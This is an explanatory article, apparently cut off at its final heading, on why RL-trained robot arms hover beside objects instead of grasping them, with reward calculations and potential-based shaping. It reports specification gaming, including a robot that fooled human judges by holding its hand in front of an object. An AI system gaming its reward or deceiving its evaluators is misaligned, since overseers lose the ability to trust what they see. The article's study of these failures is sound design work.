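# Robots that hover instead of grasping: proximity rewards and specification gaming

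## How a robot is trained to grasp, and what hovering is

Hovering is a fault in robot arms that learn to pick things up by trial and error. The arm moves its gripper to the object, stops beside or just above it, and stays there until the attempt runs out of time. One user of Isaac Lab, Nvidia's software for training simulated robots, complained in a forum post, *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, that the robot "could only go close but not pick up". An engineer's blog post, *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, describes a long struggle with the same behaviour in an arm meant to lift a cube.

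Engineers train these arms with reinforcement learning. They don't program the movements but write a rule that gives points, and a learning algorithm adjusts the arm's behaviour to collect more of them. Arms hover for more than one reason, but the first cause to suspect is usually a rule that gives points for being near the object.

### One grasping task

*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* contains a standard version of the task for ManiSkill, a widely used robot simulator. A red cube lies at a random spot on a table. The arm has to grasp it and carry it to a target point on the table or up to about 30 cm above it. The attempt succeeds if the cube ends up within 2.5 cm of the target and the arm is almost still.

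The state is the list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment. Here it includes the positions and orientations of the gripper and the cube, the offset between them, and the position of the target. The simulator also reports whether the gripper is holding the cube. A real robot has no such readout, so some people instead check whether the gripper can close fully, according to a comment in the code.

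An action is a command that tells the robot how far to move each joint and what to do with the fingers in the next moment. An arm with a simple two-fingered gripper needs only a few numbers per action. *HANDFUL* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a seven-joint arm with a four-fingered hand, and each action takes 23 numbers, 7 for the arm and 16 for the hand.

The policy is the rule an agent (here the arm and the software that drives it) uses to choose its next action. It is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action. Before training, the numbers inside the network are random, so the arm moves aimlessly. Each action changes the scene, which gives the policy a new state, and the loop repeats. In ManiSkill's task, an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The simulator then resets the arm, places the cube somewhere else and starts again.

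At every step the agent also receives a reward, which is a single number. What the algorithm tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Foong and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a reward ten steps away counts for 60% of its full value, and one fifty steps away for about 8%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when a task has no fixed end, and it amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, which is 5% when γ is 0.95.

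Training then runs many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Picking up the cube affects this process only through the reward. If two behaviours produce the same return, nothing in the algorithm favours the one an onlooker would call a grasp.

### Why a reward for success alone is too rare

The obvious reward is 1 when the cube reaches the target and 0 at every other moment. This is a sparse reward, one that arrives only on completion of the task. It matches what the engineer wants very closely, but it is hard to obtain for the first time. Using random commands, an untrained arm would have to lower the gripper over the cube with its fingers open and lined up with the sides, close them at the right moment and keep them closed all the way to the target. Until that happens, every episode returns 0, whether the arm moves towards the cube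 or away from it. The algorithm can't improve because it learns from differences in return.

Foong and colleagues trained their grasping policies for 6 million steps in episodes of 75 steps, or 80,000 episodes. Suppose that random movement picked up the block once in 100,000 episodes (an invented figure). An arm that moved at random for the whole run would have a 45% chance of never getting a reward. If it did get one, that would be a single success among tens of thousands of episodes without one, which is very little to learn a skill from.

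Packt's *Developing strategies to solve the Kuka environment*, a textbook chapter about a simulated industrial arm, calls grasping a "hard-exploration problem" for this reason. One of its remedies is to slow the arm's vertical movement, which makes a lucky grasp a bit more likely. The other, far more common remedy is to change the reward.

### Paying for closeness

A shaping reward is an extra reward for intermediate behaviour, which the engineer adds to make learning easier. In grasping, the first intermediate step is getting to the object, so many grasping rewards include a proximity reward: a shaping reward that pays at every step according to how close the gripper is. ManiSkill computes it as

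1 − tanh(5d)

where d is the distance in metres from a point between the gripper's fingertips to the centre of the cube. The function tanh is 0 at zero and climbs towards 1 as its input grows, so the reward is 1 when the two points coincide and fades towards 0 far away. The 5 sets how quickly it fades, and engineers choose it to taste. The example reward in SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another simulator, has a 10 in its place.

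| Distance | 1 − tanh(5d) | 1 − tanh(10d) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| 10 cm | 0.538 | 0.238 |
| 1 cm | 0.950 | 0.900 |

With this term in place, the random twitches no longer all score the same. With the constant at 5, moving one centimetre closer raises the reward per step by about 0.009 at 30 cm, and by about 0.05 between 2 cm and 1 cm. These gains are small, but they occur at every step of every episode, so the algorithm can learn from them. After some training, the arm goes to the cube fairly reliably. It now spends its time in the only region where randomly closing the fingers has a fair chance of catching something, and it occasionally earns the grasp reward, which was out of reach before. With the larger constant, the reward is nearly zero at 30 cm, so the algorithm has less to learn from at that distance.

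The formula depends only on d, not on whether the fingers are closed or the cube has left the table. An arm that stays 1 cm from the cube's centre collects 0.95 per step for as long as the episode lasts, so it can earn reward by hovering without grasping. Shaping can make an otherwise intractable task learnable, but, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out, it also replaces the true objective with a proxy that may be exploited.

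A proximity reward does not always lead to hovering. Foong and colleagues used the same formula, measuring distance from the palm of the hand to the block, and their nine grasping policies succeeded in about 95% of attempts on average. Their full reward multiplied the proximity term by 2 and a term for lifting the block towards its goal by 40, and it had several further terms for the fingers. ManiSkill's reward also includes terms for holding the cube and bringing it to the target. Whether an arm hovers therefore depends less on the presence of a proximity term than on how large that term is relative to the other rewards and how easily the arm can obtain those.

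### Specification gaming

Hovering to earn a proximity reward looks like a small example of a much wider pattern. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article published by the AI company DeepMind, gave that pattern its usual definition: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then, including a boat in a racing game that circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

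The article distinguishes designing a learning algorithm from designing a reward. An algorithm designer wants agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. For that purpose, a loophole in the objective doesn't matter, and an agent that finds one is even a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can discover unexpected ways of scoring. The same behaviour is a failure for a reward designer, who wants an objective that leads agents to the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to how the task is specified, not to the algorithm.

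If the reward really is higher for staying beside the cube than for picking it up, then an algorithm that produces a hovering arm has worked correctly. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the line of code that computes the reward. But a video of an arm hanging motionless over a cube isn't enough to tell whether hovering had the higher reward, because it doesn't show what reward the alternatives would have received.

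### Three explanations for the same video

Hovering may be the best policy under the reward as written. This happens when the total discounted reward for staying near the cube until the episode ends is larger than the total for trying to grasp it, including fumbled attempts. In that case, hovering fits the definition of specification gaming, and more training will not help because it only makes the arm better at hovering.

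It may also be that grasping would earn more, but the algorithm has failed to find it. This is stuck learning, and the policy has settled at what is called a local optimum. Suppose an arm has learned to hold its gripper a centimetre from the cube. If it closes its fingers slightly off-centre, it knocks the cube away and the proximity reward drops. Clumsy attempts to grasp therefore score worse than no attempt, and an algorithm that proceeds by small improvements goes back to hovering before it has found a clean grasp. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022), a study in which a simulated arm learns to stack boxes, warns that careless reward shaping can introduce such a local optimum.

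Whether a stuck arm is gaming its specification depends partly on how the term is defined. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that announced a master list of such cases, reserves the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", while conceding that the category is somewhat vague. By that standard a stuck arm does not qualify, because it is missing out on reward it could have had. The case is not clear-cut, though, since the engineer's own shaping term may have caused the arm to get stuck. The distinction is still useful for choosing a fix. An arm that hovers because hovering earns the most reward needs a different reward, whereas a stuck one may need only better exploration, or a starting position with the cube already between its fingers.

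The remaining explanation is that the robot learned to hover from human judgments, with no reward for distance. Instead of writing a reward formula, engineers can ask people to watch clips of the robot and pick the better ones, then train a reward model, a model that supplies the reward, to predict those choices. If a gripper in front of an object looks on screen like a gripper around it, people will pick those clips and the reward model will learn to score them highly. The arm then hovers because doing so fools the people judging it. This is also specification gaming, but the flaw comes from human misjudgment, so no one could find it by reading a reward formula.

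The famous grasping robot in catalogues of specification gaming fooled its human judges. It comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on human choices between pairs of clips, without access to a reward function. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's own account of that work, described a robot that was meant to pick things up but instead held its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The robot had no proximity reward, but readers who know about such rewards can easily take it for an example of one gone wrong, because Krakovna and colleagues later described it as "hovering". Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, classify it as exploitation of human perception and note that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. A proximity reward would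 probably have worked against the trick, since it measures distance in three dimensions, including the depth that the judges couldn't see.

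## Calculating whether hovering pays

A designer can work out before training whether a reward function gives more total reward for hovering than for grasping. The designer first needs to know whether a successful grasp ends the episode, because that greatly changes the calculation.

### When success ends the episode

Suppose an arm beside the cube earns r at every step, and completing the grasp pays a one-off bonus B and ends the episode. With no time limit, an arm that goes on hovering collects

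r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

An arm that completes the grasp now collects B and then nothing. Finishing wins only if

B > r/(1 − γ)

In a constructed example, r = 0.9, roughly the reward ManiSkill's formula gives at a distance of 2 cm. With γ = 0.99, B must exceed 90. A bonus of 10 is too small, even though it is eleven times the reward for one step of hovering, because the arm would give up 90 to get it.

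The size of the bonus required depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. With γ at 0.95, as Foong and colleagues set it, the bonus in this example would only have to exceed 18. With γ at 0.998, the value in *FOCUS* (2026), a study of simulated arms trained to work from camera images, it would have to exceed 450. Engineers raise γ to give distant rewards more weight, but this also gives more weight to the future rewards from hovering.

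Without discounting, the number of steps left replaces 1/(1 − γ). In a 100-step episode, an arm that can complete the grasp after 10 steps has 90 steps left. Hovering for those steps earns 90 × 0.9 = 81, so B must exceed 81 for grasping after 10 steps to beat never grasping. But whatever the value of B, the arm does better still by hovering almost to the end and then grasping, because it collects both the hovering reward and the bonus. Discounting removes the incentive to wait if the bonus is large enough. One more step of hovering adds r but reduces the discounted value of the bonus by (1 − γ)B, so once B exceeds r/(1 − γ), the arm does best to grasp as soon as it can.

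SAPIEN's block-lifting tutorial has a reward of this kind. The proximity term pays at most 1 per step, and lifting the cube by 2 cm pays 100 and ends the episode. The tutorial doesn't fix γ. If it is 0.99, hovering is worth at most 100, so the bonus just about covers it. But there is a second term, which grows from 0 to 1 as the cube rises through those 2 cm. An arm that holds the cube at 1.9 cm collects 0.95 per step from this term. It also collects about 0.24 from the proximity term, even if the point from which the code measures distance is 10 cm from the cube. Together these are worth about 119 over an endless episode, against about 101 for finishing. The formula therefore predicts an arm that lifts the cube almost far enough and keeps it there. (This is a prediction from the code; the tutorial only shows the arm making random movements.)

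### When the lift goes on paying

Many grasping tasks don't end when the robot succeeds. The documentation for Isaac Lab Arena, an extension of Isaac Lab, says it is standard practice during training for the robot to keep acting until the time limit (*RL Tasks*). Episodes of Isaac Lab Arena's lift task last 5 seconds and end early only if the robot drops the object (*Environment Setup and Validation*). At 50 commands per second (*Franka Lift Object Task*), a full episode has 250 steps.

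In such a task, lifting the cube typically adds a reward s at every step, and the arm still receives r because a gripper holding the cube is also close to it. An arm that can grasp reliably therefore earns r + s per step instead of r for the rest of the episode. Any positive s makes grasping worthwhile, and grasping sooner earns more.

The difficulty is with arms that can't grasp reliably. Take the worst case, in which a failed attempt knocks the cube out of reach and the arm earns nothing afterwards. Let H be the sum of the discount weights over the remaining steps, which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and there is no time limit. Hovering is worth rH. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth p(r + s)H. H cancels, and the attempt pays only if

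p > r/(r + s)

MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, the documentation for a simulated lifting task, gives reward weights of 1.5 for approaching the cube and 30 for lifting it. Trying to lift breaks even with hovering when the chance of success is 1.5/31.5, or about 4.8%.

Isaac Lab's own weights appear to be 1 for reaching and 15 for lifting, which would raise the break-even chance to 6.3%. These weights are in a configuration file printed in *How to Build a Robot Arm RL Grasping System in Isaac Lab*, a tutorial that adapts the lift task to another arm. The file carries the Isaac Lab developers' copyright notice. A training log in *Move from locomotion to interaction*, a tutorial from the chip company Arm, shows the standard task's lifting term at 11.3 after about 900 rounds of training. If the weight is 15 and the log averages over the episode, the cube was in the air for about three quarters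 of the time.

| Reward | Reaching weight (r) | Lifting weight (s) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotrixLab | 1.5 | 30 | 4.8% |
| *How to Build a Robot Arm RL Grasping System in Isaac Lab* | 1 | 15 | 6.3% |
| *FOCUS* | 10 | 15 | 40% |

These figures are rough. An arm earns the full reaching weight only at zero distance, so real hovering earns slightly less. All three rewards also include terms for bringing the lifted cube to a target, which make success more valuable. If the arm collected all of those terms in full, the break-even chance would fall to 2.7% for the tutorial and about 18% for *FOCUS*. But *FOCUS* has another term, with a weight of 8, that judging by its settings rewards closing the fingers near the cube. A hovering arm might collect that too by closing its fingers on nothing, which would bring the break-even chance back up to about 28%.

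A high break-even chance doesn't determine whether a robot learns to lift. With this same reward, both training runs of the main method in *FOCUS* reached 50% success at lifting. A policy that received the exact positions of objects reached 50% in one of its two runs, and a policy trained on camera images alone didn't reach it in either run. Two runs per method is very little evidence, and the robots in the failed runs may not have hovered, but the reward evidently allowed both results.

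### Unskilled arms and second chances

The break-even chance depends on the reward and on how much reward a failed attempt loses, while the arm's actual chance of success, p, depends on its policy and changes as it learns. Under MotrixLab's weights and the worst-case assumption, an arm that succeeds in 1% of its attempts averages about 0.3 per remaining step by trying, compared with 1.5 by hovering. An arm that succeeds half the time averages almost 16 by trying, so only the more skilled arm gets more reward from trying than from hovering, although the reward function is the same for both.

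Learning then stays stuck because the clumsy arm makes fewer attempts and gets less practice, so p stays low. Increasing the lifting reward, as is usually advised, helps only if it brings the break-even chance below the arm's current p.

Two forum threads fit this account, although neither establishes it. In *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a user had successfully trained a Franka, a common research arm, on the lift task. After switching to another robot and making small changes to the reward and the object's positions, the user reported that the robot only went close to the object. In *PPO for rl_games vs skrl*, a user ran one lift task with two software libraries that implement the same learning algorithm. The robot completed the task with one library but, with the other, reached the object and couldn't grasp it. A reward that made hovering the best strategy would not explain that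 difference.

The worst case is often too pessimistic, because a failed grasp may only push the cube a few centimetres. If the arm can return to hovering afterwards, failure costs it a limited amount L, and an attempt pays if

p·s·H > (1 − p)·L

The left side is the expected gain from lifting, and the right side is the expected loss from failing. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the arm without proximity reward for ten steps. With MotrixLab's weights and H = 100, L is then 15, and the break-even chance of success drops from 4.8% to 0.5%. If the arm instead loses everything it could still have earned by hovering, L is rH and the inequality becomes p > r/(r + s) again.

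The same test applies to each further attempt, so if trying once is worthwhile, trying again usually is too. An arm with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. The incentive to try fades only near the time limit, when few steps remain to collect reward for a lifted cube.

In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), real-robot episodes end once the arm exceeds 10 unsuccessful grasps. If a task with positive step rewards had such a rule, the first ten failures would each lose fairly little reward, but the eleventh would lose all the reward left in the episode. After ten failures, hovering could therefore yield more reward than another attempt.

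### The sign of the step reward

An agent has an incentive to prolong an episode if its step rewards are positive, and to end it if they are negative. The arm-reaching task in Gymnasium, a standard collection of training environments, uses negative rewards. At every step the agent loses an amount proportional to the distance between fingertip and target, plus a penalty for large actions. An arm that hovers at a distance therefore loses reward at every step. In a task that ended on success, an arm with such a reward would have a reason to finish even without a bonus.

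The arm would have the same reason to end the episode by failing. As a constructed example, suppose a lifting task gives a penalty of 0.5 per step and ends when the cube falls off the table. With γ = 0.99, an arm that can't yet grasp gets a total discounted penalty of 50 if it never ends the episode, but no further penalty once it sweeps the cube onto the floor. To discourage this, the designer has to set a penalty of more than 50 for dropping the cube, which is the formula for B with the sign reversed.

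Subtracting a constant from every step's reward is therefore harmless only if all episodes have the same length. If an agent can end the episode early, the subtraction can make a hovering arm try to finish or fail as quickly as possible. A single reward can also encourage hovering at some distances and ending the episode early at others. The reaching reward in NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Results* subtracts 0.2 per metre of distance and adds up to 0.1 for closeness. If the closeness term has the usual tanh form, the sum of these two terms is negative beyond about 11 cm from the target and positive within that distance.

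*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the methods it examined, a trained classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. The methods implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends, so the first formula gives the agent a hidden bonus for prolonging the episode, whatever the expert did.

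The paper's smallest example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. Under the positive formula with γ = 0.99, the reward is about 0.3 for the step from the first state to the second, 0.477 for the step to the goal and almost nothing for the step back. The total return is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour. An agent can therefore increase its return by moving in loops or taking tiny steps near states the expert visited, which looks very much like hovering even though the reward doesn't include distance.

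Kostrikov and colleagues showed how strong the bias was by fixing D at 0.5 for every move, so that the reward carried no information about the expert. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying in the episode earned reward. The bias did harm when a simulated Kuka arm had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. The positive formula failed completely on these tasks, even with 600 human demonstrations. A third formula can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so agents often ended episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

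They fixed this by having the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of automatically setting it to zero. If that reward is *a* per step, finishing earns an extra γ*a*/(1 − γ), so finishing now also collects the kind of long sum that made hovering attractive. With this change, the Kuka arm quickly learned from the demonstrations.

### Time limits

With a limit of N remaining steps, hovering is worth

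r(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

For r = 0.9, γ = 0.99 and 90 steps left, hovering is worth about 54, compared with 90 if there were no time limit. Whether a bonus of 60 is enough depends on how the learning software treats the time limit.

The algorithm can treat the time limit as a real ending, with no reward afterwards, or it can add its own estimate of the reward that would have followed if the episode had continued, which is called bootstrapping. For a hovering arm, that estimate is the reward for more hovering, so the value of hovering goes back up to 90 and the bonus of 60 is too small. The developer of skrl, one of the two libraries in *PPO for rl_games vs skrl*, reported that bootstrapping at the time limit gave better average rewards. Bootstrapping doesn't distort the comparison on a task that keeps rewarding the lift, since it also raises the value of holding the cube, but the designer of a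 one-off bonus needs to account for it.

### Penalties for moving and for disturbing the object

A robot arm incurs movement penalties when it tries to grasp an object, but not when it stays still. The *grasp_reward* in BEHAVIOR, a Stanford simulation project, combines rewards for closeness and for holding the object with penalties for large actions, excessive gripper movement and collisions. These penalties make sense on a real robot, but each also penalizes a clumsy attempt more than hovering.

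The penalties sometimes grow during training. In MotrixLab's reward and the Isaac Lab tutorial's, the weights on abrupt changes of command and on joint speed rise from 0.0001 to 0.1 after 10,000 steps. The speed penalty uses the sum of squared joint velocities, so for an arm with seven joints each turning at 1 radian per second, it rises from 0.0007 per step to 0.7, which is most of the reaching reward in the tutorial.

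A user in *Lift Task Kinova Drifting Away from Task* described an arm that approached the cube but started backing away around training round 500, with its gripper mostly open. A reply partly blamed the rising penalties. Isaac Lab Arena's sample log records 1,536 steps across 64 simulated robots in one round, or 24 steps each. At that rate, the 10,000 steps before the penalties rise take about 417 rounds. If the user kept these defaults, the penalties rose shortly before the arm began to retreat. Nobody in the thread tested this explanation by holding the penalties constant.

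Penalties for disturbing the object apply especially to failed attempts. They discourage a hand from batting the object around, but they also add to L, so the break-even chance changes if their weights change during training. *GOTT* (2026), a study of robot hands, includes terms for keeping the object's position and rotation stable. The weights on these terms start at 10 and change gradually during training, while those for distance, contact and lifting stay fixed.

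If M is the movement cost of one attempt, the full condition is

p·s·H > (1 − p)·L + M

The following hypothetical cases use the tutorial's weights, r = 1 and s = 15, with H = 100. The total movement penalty assumes 20 steps at the later value of 0.7.

| Cost of an attempt | L | M | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure costs ten steps of proximity reward | 10 | 0 | 0.7% |
| The same, plus movement | 10 | 14 | 1.6% |
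| The same, plus a penalty of 50 for disturbing the cube | 60 | 14 | 4.7% |
| Failure loses the cube for good, movement is free | 100 | 0 | 6.3% |

A penalty that seems small beside the reward for a successful lift can thus matter a lot for an arm that rarely succeeds. In the third case, an arm with a 2% chance of success would get more reward on average by hovering, but it would have got more by attempting the lift before the designer added the disturbance penalty.

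### A procedure for any grasping reward

1. Add up everything a hovering arm earns per step, including terms meant for other behaviour. This is r. Terms can pay by accident: Isaac Lab Arena's sample log already shows some lifting reward after one round of training, probably because the object starts 5.5 cm up, above the 4 cm that counts as lifted, and drops onto the table.
2. List what ends an episode and find out whether the software bootstraps at the time limit. If it does, H = 1/(1 − γ). If not, H = (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), or simply N without discounting.
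3. If success ends the episode, check that B exceeds rH. Repeat the check for every unfinished state the arm could hold, such as a cube just below the required height. Check also whether the software multiplies rewards by the length of a time step, which would shrink a one-off bonus too. If the necessary bonus is impractically large, a different form of shaping may be better, such as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.
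4. If the lift goes on paying, estimate s, L and M. The break-even chance is (L + M)/(sH + L).
5. Estimate the untrained arm's chance of success by letting it make a few thousand random attempts from a position beside the object. If that is well below the break-even chance, expect the arm to get stuck, and make failure cheaper or the first grasps easier.
6. If r is negative, compare finishing with the quickest way to fail, and set the penalty for failure above |r|H.
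7. If any weights change during training, repeat the calculation with the final ones.

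## Paying for progress instead of closeness

A designer who finds that a robot collects reward by hovering can either keep the proximity reward and add a larger bonus for grasping, or reward progress instead of closeness. A gripper that stays 2 cm from a cube makes no progress, so it would receive no reward. But progress rewards also have a loophole, which researchers encountered in the 1990s.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

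Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost none for driving away. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their description of the bicycle circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and kept it on the way back.

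Klassen reproduces the fault in a toy problem without discounting. A row of states leads to a goal, each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives -1, so going forward and back earns a net reward of 1. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

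*Shaping*, a Brown University lecture (Parr, 2024), pairs the bicycle example with a soccer robot. The robot was supposed to score goals, but its designers added a reward for getting the ball, so it "vibrates", touching the ball over and over without ever trying to score. This is closer to hovering than the bicycle example is, because the robot earns its reward by staying at the ball.

In both cases the agent could make a net gain in reward by returning to where it had been. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that allow this, and identified which shaping rewards avoid it.

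### Potential-based shaping

Their solution starts by assigning a score Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when the score rises and loses reward when it falls. In Klassen's toy problem, the states before the goal get scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3, so a round trip gives a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

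The γ in the formula corrects for discounting. Suppose the score is 0.1 far from a cube and 0.9 beside it. Without γ in the formula, an arm would gain 0.8 by moving in and lose 0.8 by moving out one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts for only 0.792, so the round trip yields a net reward of 0.008.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof compares an original task, which pays R, with a shaped task, which pays R + F. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return in the original task for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation:

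Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′, and max picks the best next action a′. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation.

Klassen's slides then subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, they also add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, which changes nothing:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

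The terms R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the reward in the shaped task. Q\* − Φ now appears on both sides where Q\* did before, so it satisfies the shaped task's Bellman equation. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, and Q\* − Φ is therefore the value of each action in the shaped task.

Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). If closing the fingers had a value 3 higher than waiting, it still does. The best action in each state is therefore the same in both tasks, and so is the best policy. Klassen adds that values shift by Φ(s) under any policy, however bad, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one.

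Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, may lead to a worse policy. In Parr's version, every shaping reward of another form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

That environment need not be the one the designer is using. Foong and colleagues' robot hand learned to grasp even though it was directly rewarded for closeness. The converse removes only the guarantee that holds for every environment, so a designer who uses a plain proximity reward has to calculate whether hovering would earn more than grasping in the particular task.

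### What a hovering gripper earns

If the score Φ is ManiSkill's closeness formula, it is about 0.9 at 2 cm from the cube. With γ = 0.99, a robot hovering there receives a reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step. It would receive +0.9 per step if the same formula were used as an ordinary proximity reward.

Minus the distance in metres is another natural score. At 2 cm, Φ is −0.02, and hovering earns 0.99 × (−0.02) + 0.02 = +0.0002 per step. This looks like a tiny reward for hovering, while the other score seems to discourage it. Neither has any effect on which policy is best, as the sum over an episode shows:

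(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbours. After n steps, only

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

is left. In an endless episode the first term shrinks to nothing, provided the score stays within fixed bounds, and the total is −Φ(s₀). The arm can't influence that number, because it depends only on where the episode began.

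The table follows three arms that start where Φ is 0.1 and can reach the cube, where Φ is 0.9, in a single step.

| Behaviour | Shaping reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away | −0.001 at every step | −0.1 |
| Moves in and hovers | +0.791 once, then −0.009 at every step | −0.1 |
| Moves in and out forever | +0.791 and −0.801 in turn | −0.1 |

The second arm gets a large reward for its approach, then gradually loses all of it while it hovers. If the score were minus the distance and the arms started 30 cm away, all three totals would be +0.3. An arm waiting at 30 cm would earn 0.003 per step, fifteen times as much as one hovering at 2 cm, but the arm that moved in would already have earned 0.28 for approaching.

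Any difference in return between policies must therefore come from the task reward. A clumsy arm also no longer lowers its total shaping reward by knocking the cube away. If nothing else penalizes movement or failure, even a 1% chance of a successful lift makes an attempt worthwhile.

### Leaving out the discount

Programmers often write the shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. Parr mentions this habit, and *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) contains an example. In its soccer task, a team earns 100 for a goal and 10 times the decrease in the ball's distance from the opponents' goal since the last step. Early in training, the team also earns 0.1 times the decrease in its closest player's distance from the ball.

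A line of algebra shows how much this simplification matters:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is correct potential-based shaping. The remainder is the ordinary proximity reward multiplied by 1 − γ, or 1% of it when γ = 0.99. If the score runs from 0 to 1, the remainder adds up to at most 1 over an endless episode, about what the full proximity reward gives in a single step. Leaving out γ can therefore reverse the order of two policies only if their task returns differ by less than 1. This error is serious if success earns a reward of 0.5, but negligible if it earns 100.

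The soccer task also departs from the theory by suspending the approach reward while the ball is moving, so that kicking the ball away doesn't count against the player. In principle this reopens the bicycle's loophole, since the player loses no reward as the ball rolls away and can earn more by walking up to it once it stops. But the approach reward is tiny compared with the other two reward terms, and the designers remove it once the team faces real opponents.

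Some engineers leave out γ on purpose. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that the discounted form could make training unstable. They set γ to 1 inside the shaping reward, kept it at 0.99 in the learning algorithm, and accepted that this technically gives up the guarantee. Training became much faster and more stable. They cite earlier work by Grześ and Kudenko on how the discount can change the size and even the sign of the shaping reward.

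The discounted form can give a negative reward for progress. When the gripper is 2 cm from the cube and ManiSkill's formula is the score, the reward is positive only if the gripper moves at least 1.8 mm closer in one step, or about 9 cm per second at 50 commands per second. A gripper that approaches more slowly gets a negative reward at every step, even though it is correctly moving toward the cube. The total reward over the episode is still correct, but an algorithm estimates that total poorly early in training.

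### Getting the end of an episode wrong

When an episode actually ends after n steps, the cancellation leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return. This term vanishes in an endless episode. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes it, whatever value the distance formula gives there.

Suppose a designer forgets this in a task that ends when the gripper presses too hard on the cube. An arm that rams the cube at step 10, with Φ at 0.9, keeps 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81, while an arm that hovers forever keeps nothing. If neither can grasp yet, the shaping reward makes ramming the cube the better policy.

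With a final potential of zero, the last step of a successful grasp has a shaping reward of −0.9, which takes back what the arm received for approaching. A hovering arm loses the same 0.9 gradually. A programmer who sees the deduction in a log may mistake it for a bug and delete it, because the arm loses reward just as it succeeds. If the reward for success is 1, finishing is worth 0.1 from that point and hovering is worth −0.9, so the difference is 1, as it would be without shaping.

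Time limits need separate care because they can leave a small reward for hovering. If an episode stops after 100 steps and the software treats this as a true end, an arm near the cube at that moment keeps 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.33. This is far less than the 57 that a plain proximity reward would give for hovering through all 100 steps, but it can matter when the task reward is small. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and an arm beside the cube at step 50 can either try to grasp at once or hover to the end. If failure would put the cube out of reach, trying is better only if the chance of success exceeds about 54%. With a reward of 10, the threshold falls to about 5.4%.

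Bootstrapping at the time limit removes the leftover, because a hovering arm's estimated future reward includes the remaining deductions, worth −0.33 after discounting. Setting the potential to zero at the limit also removes it. Doing both subtracts the amount twice, which penalizes an arm for being near the cube when time runs out.

### Scores that change during training

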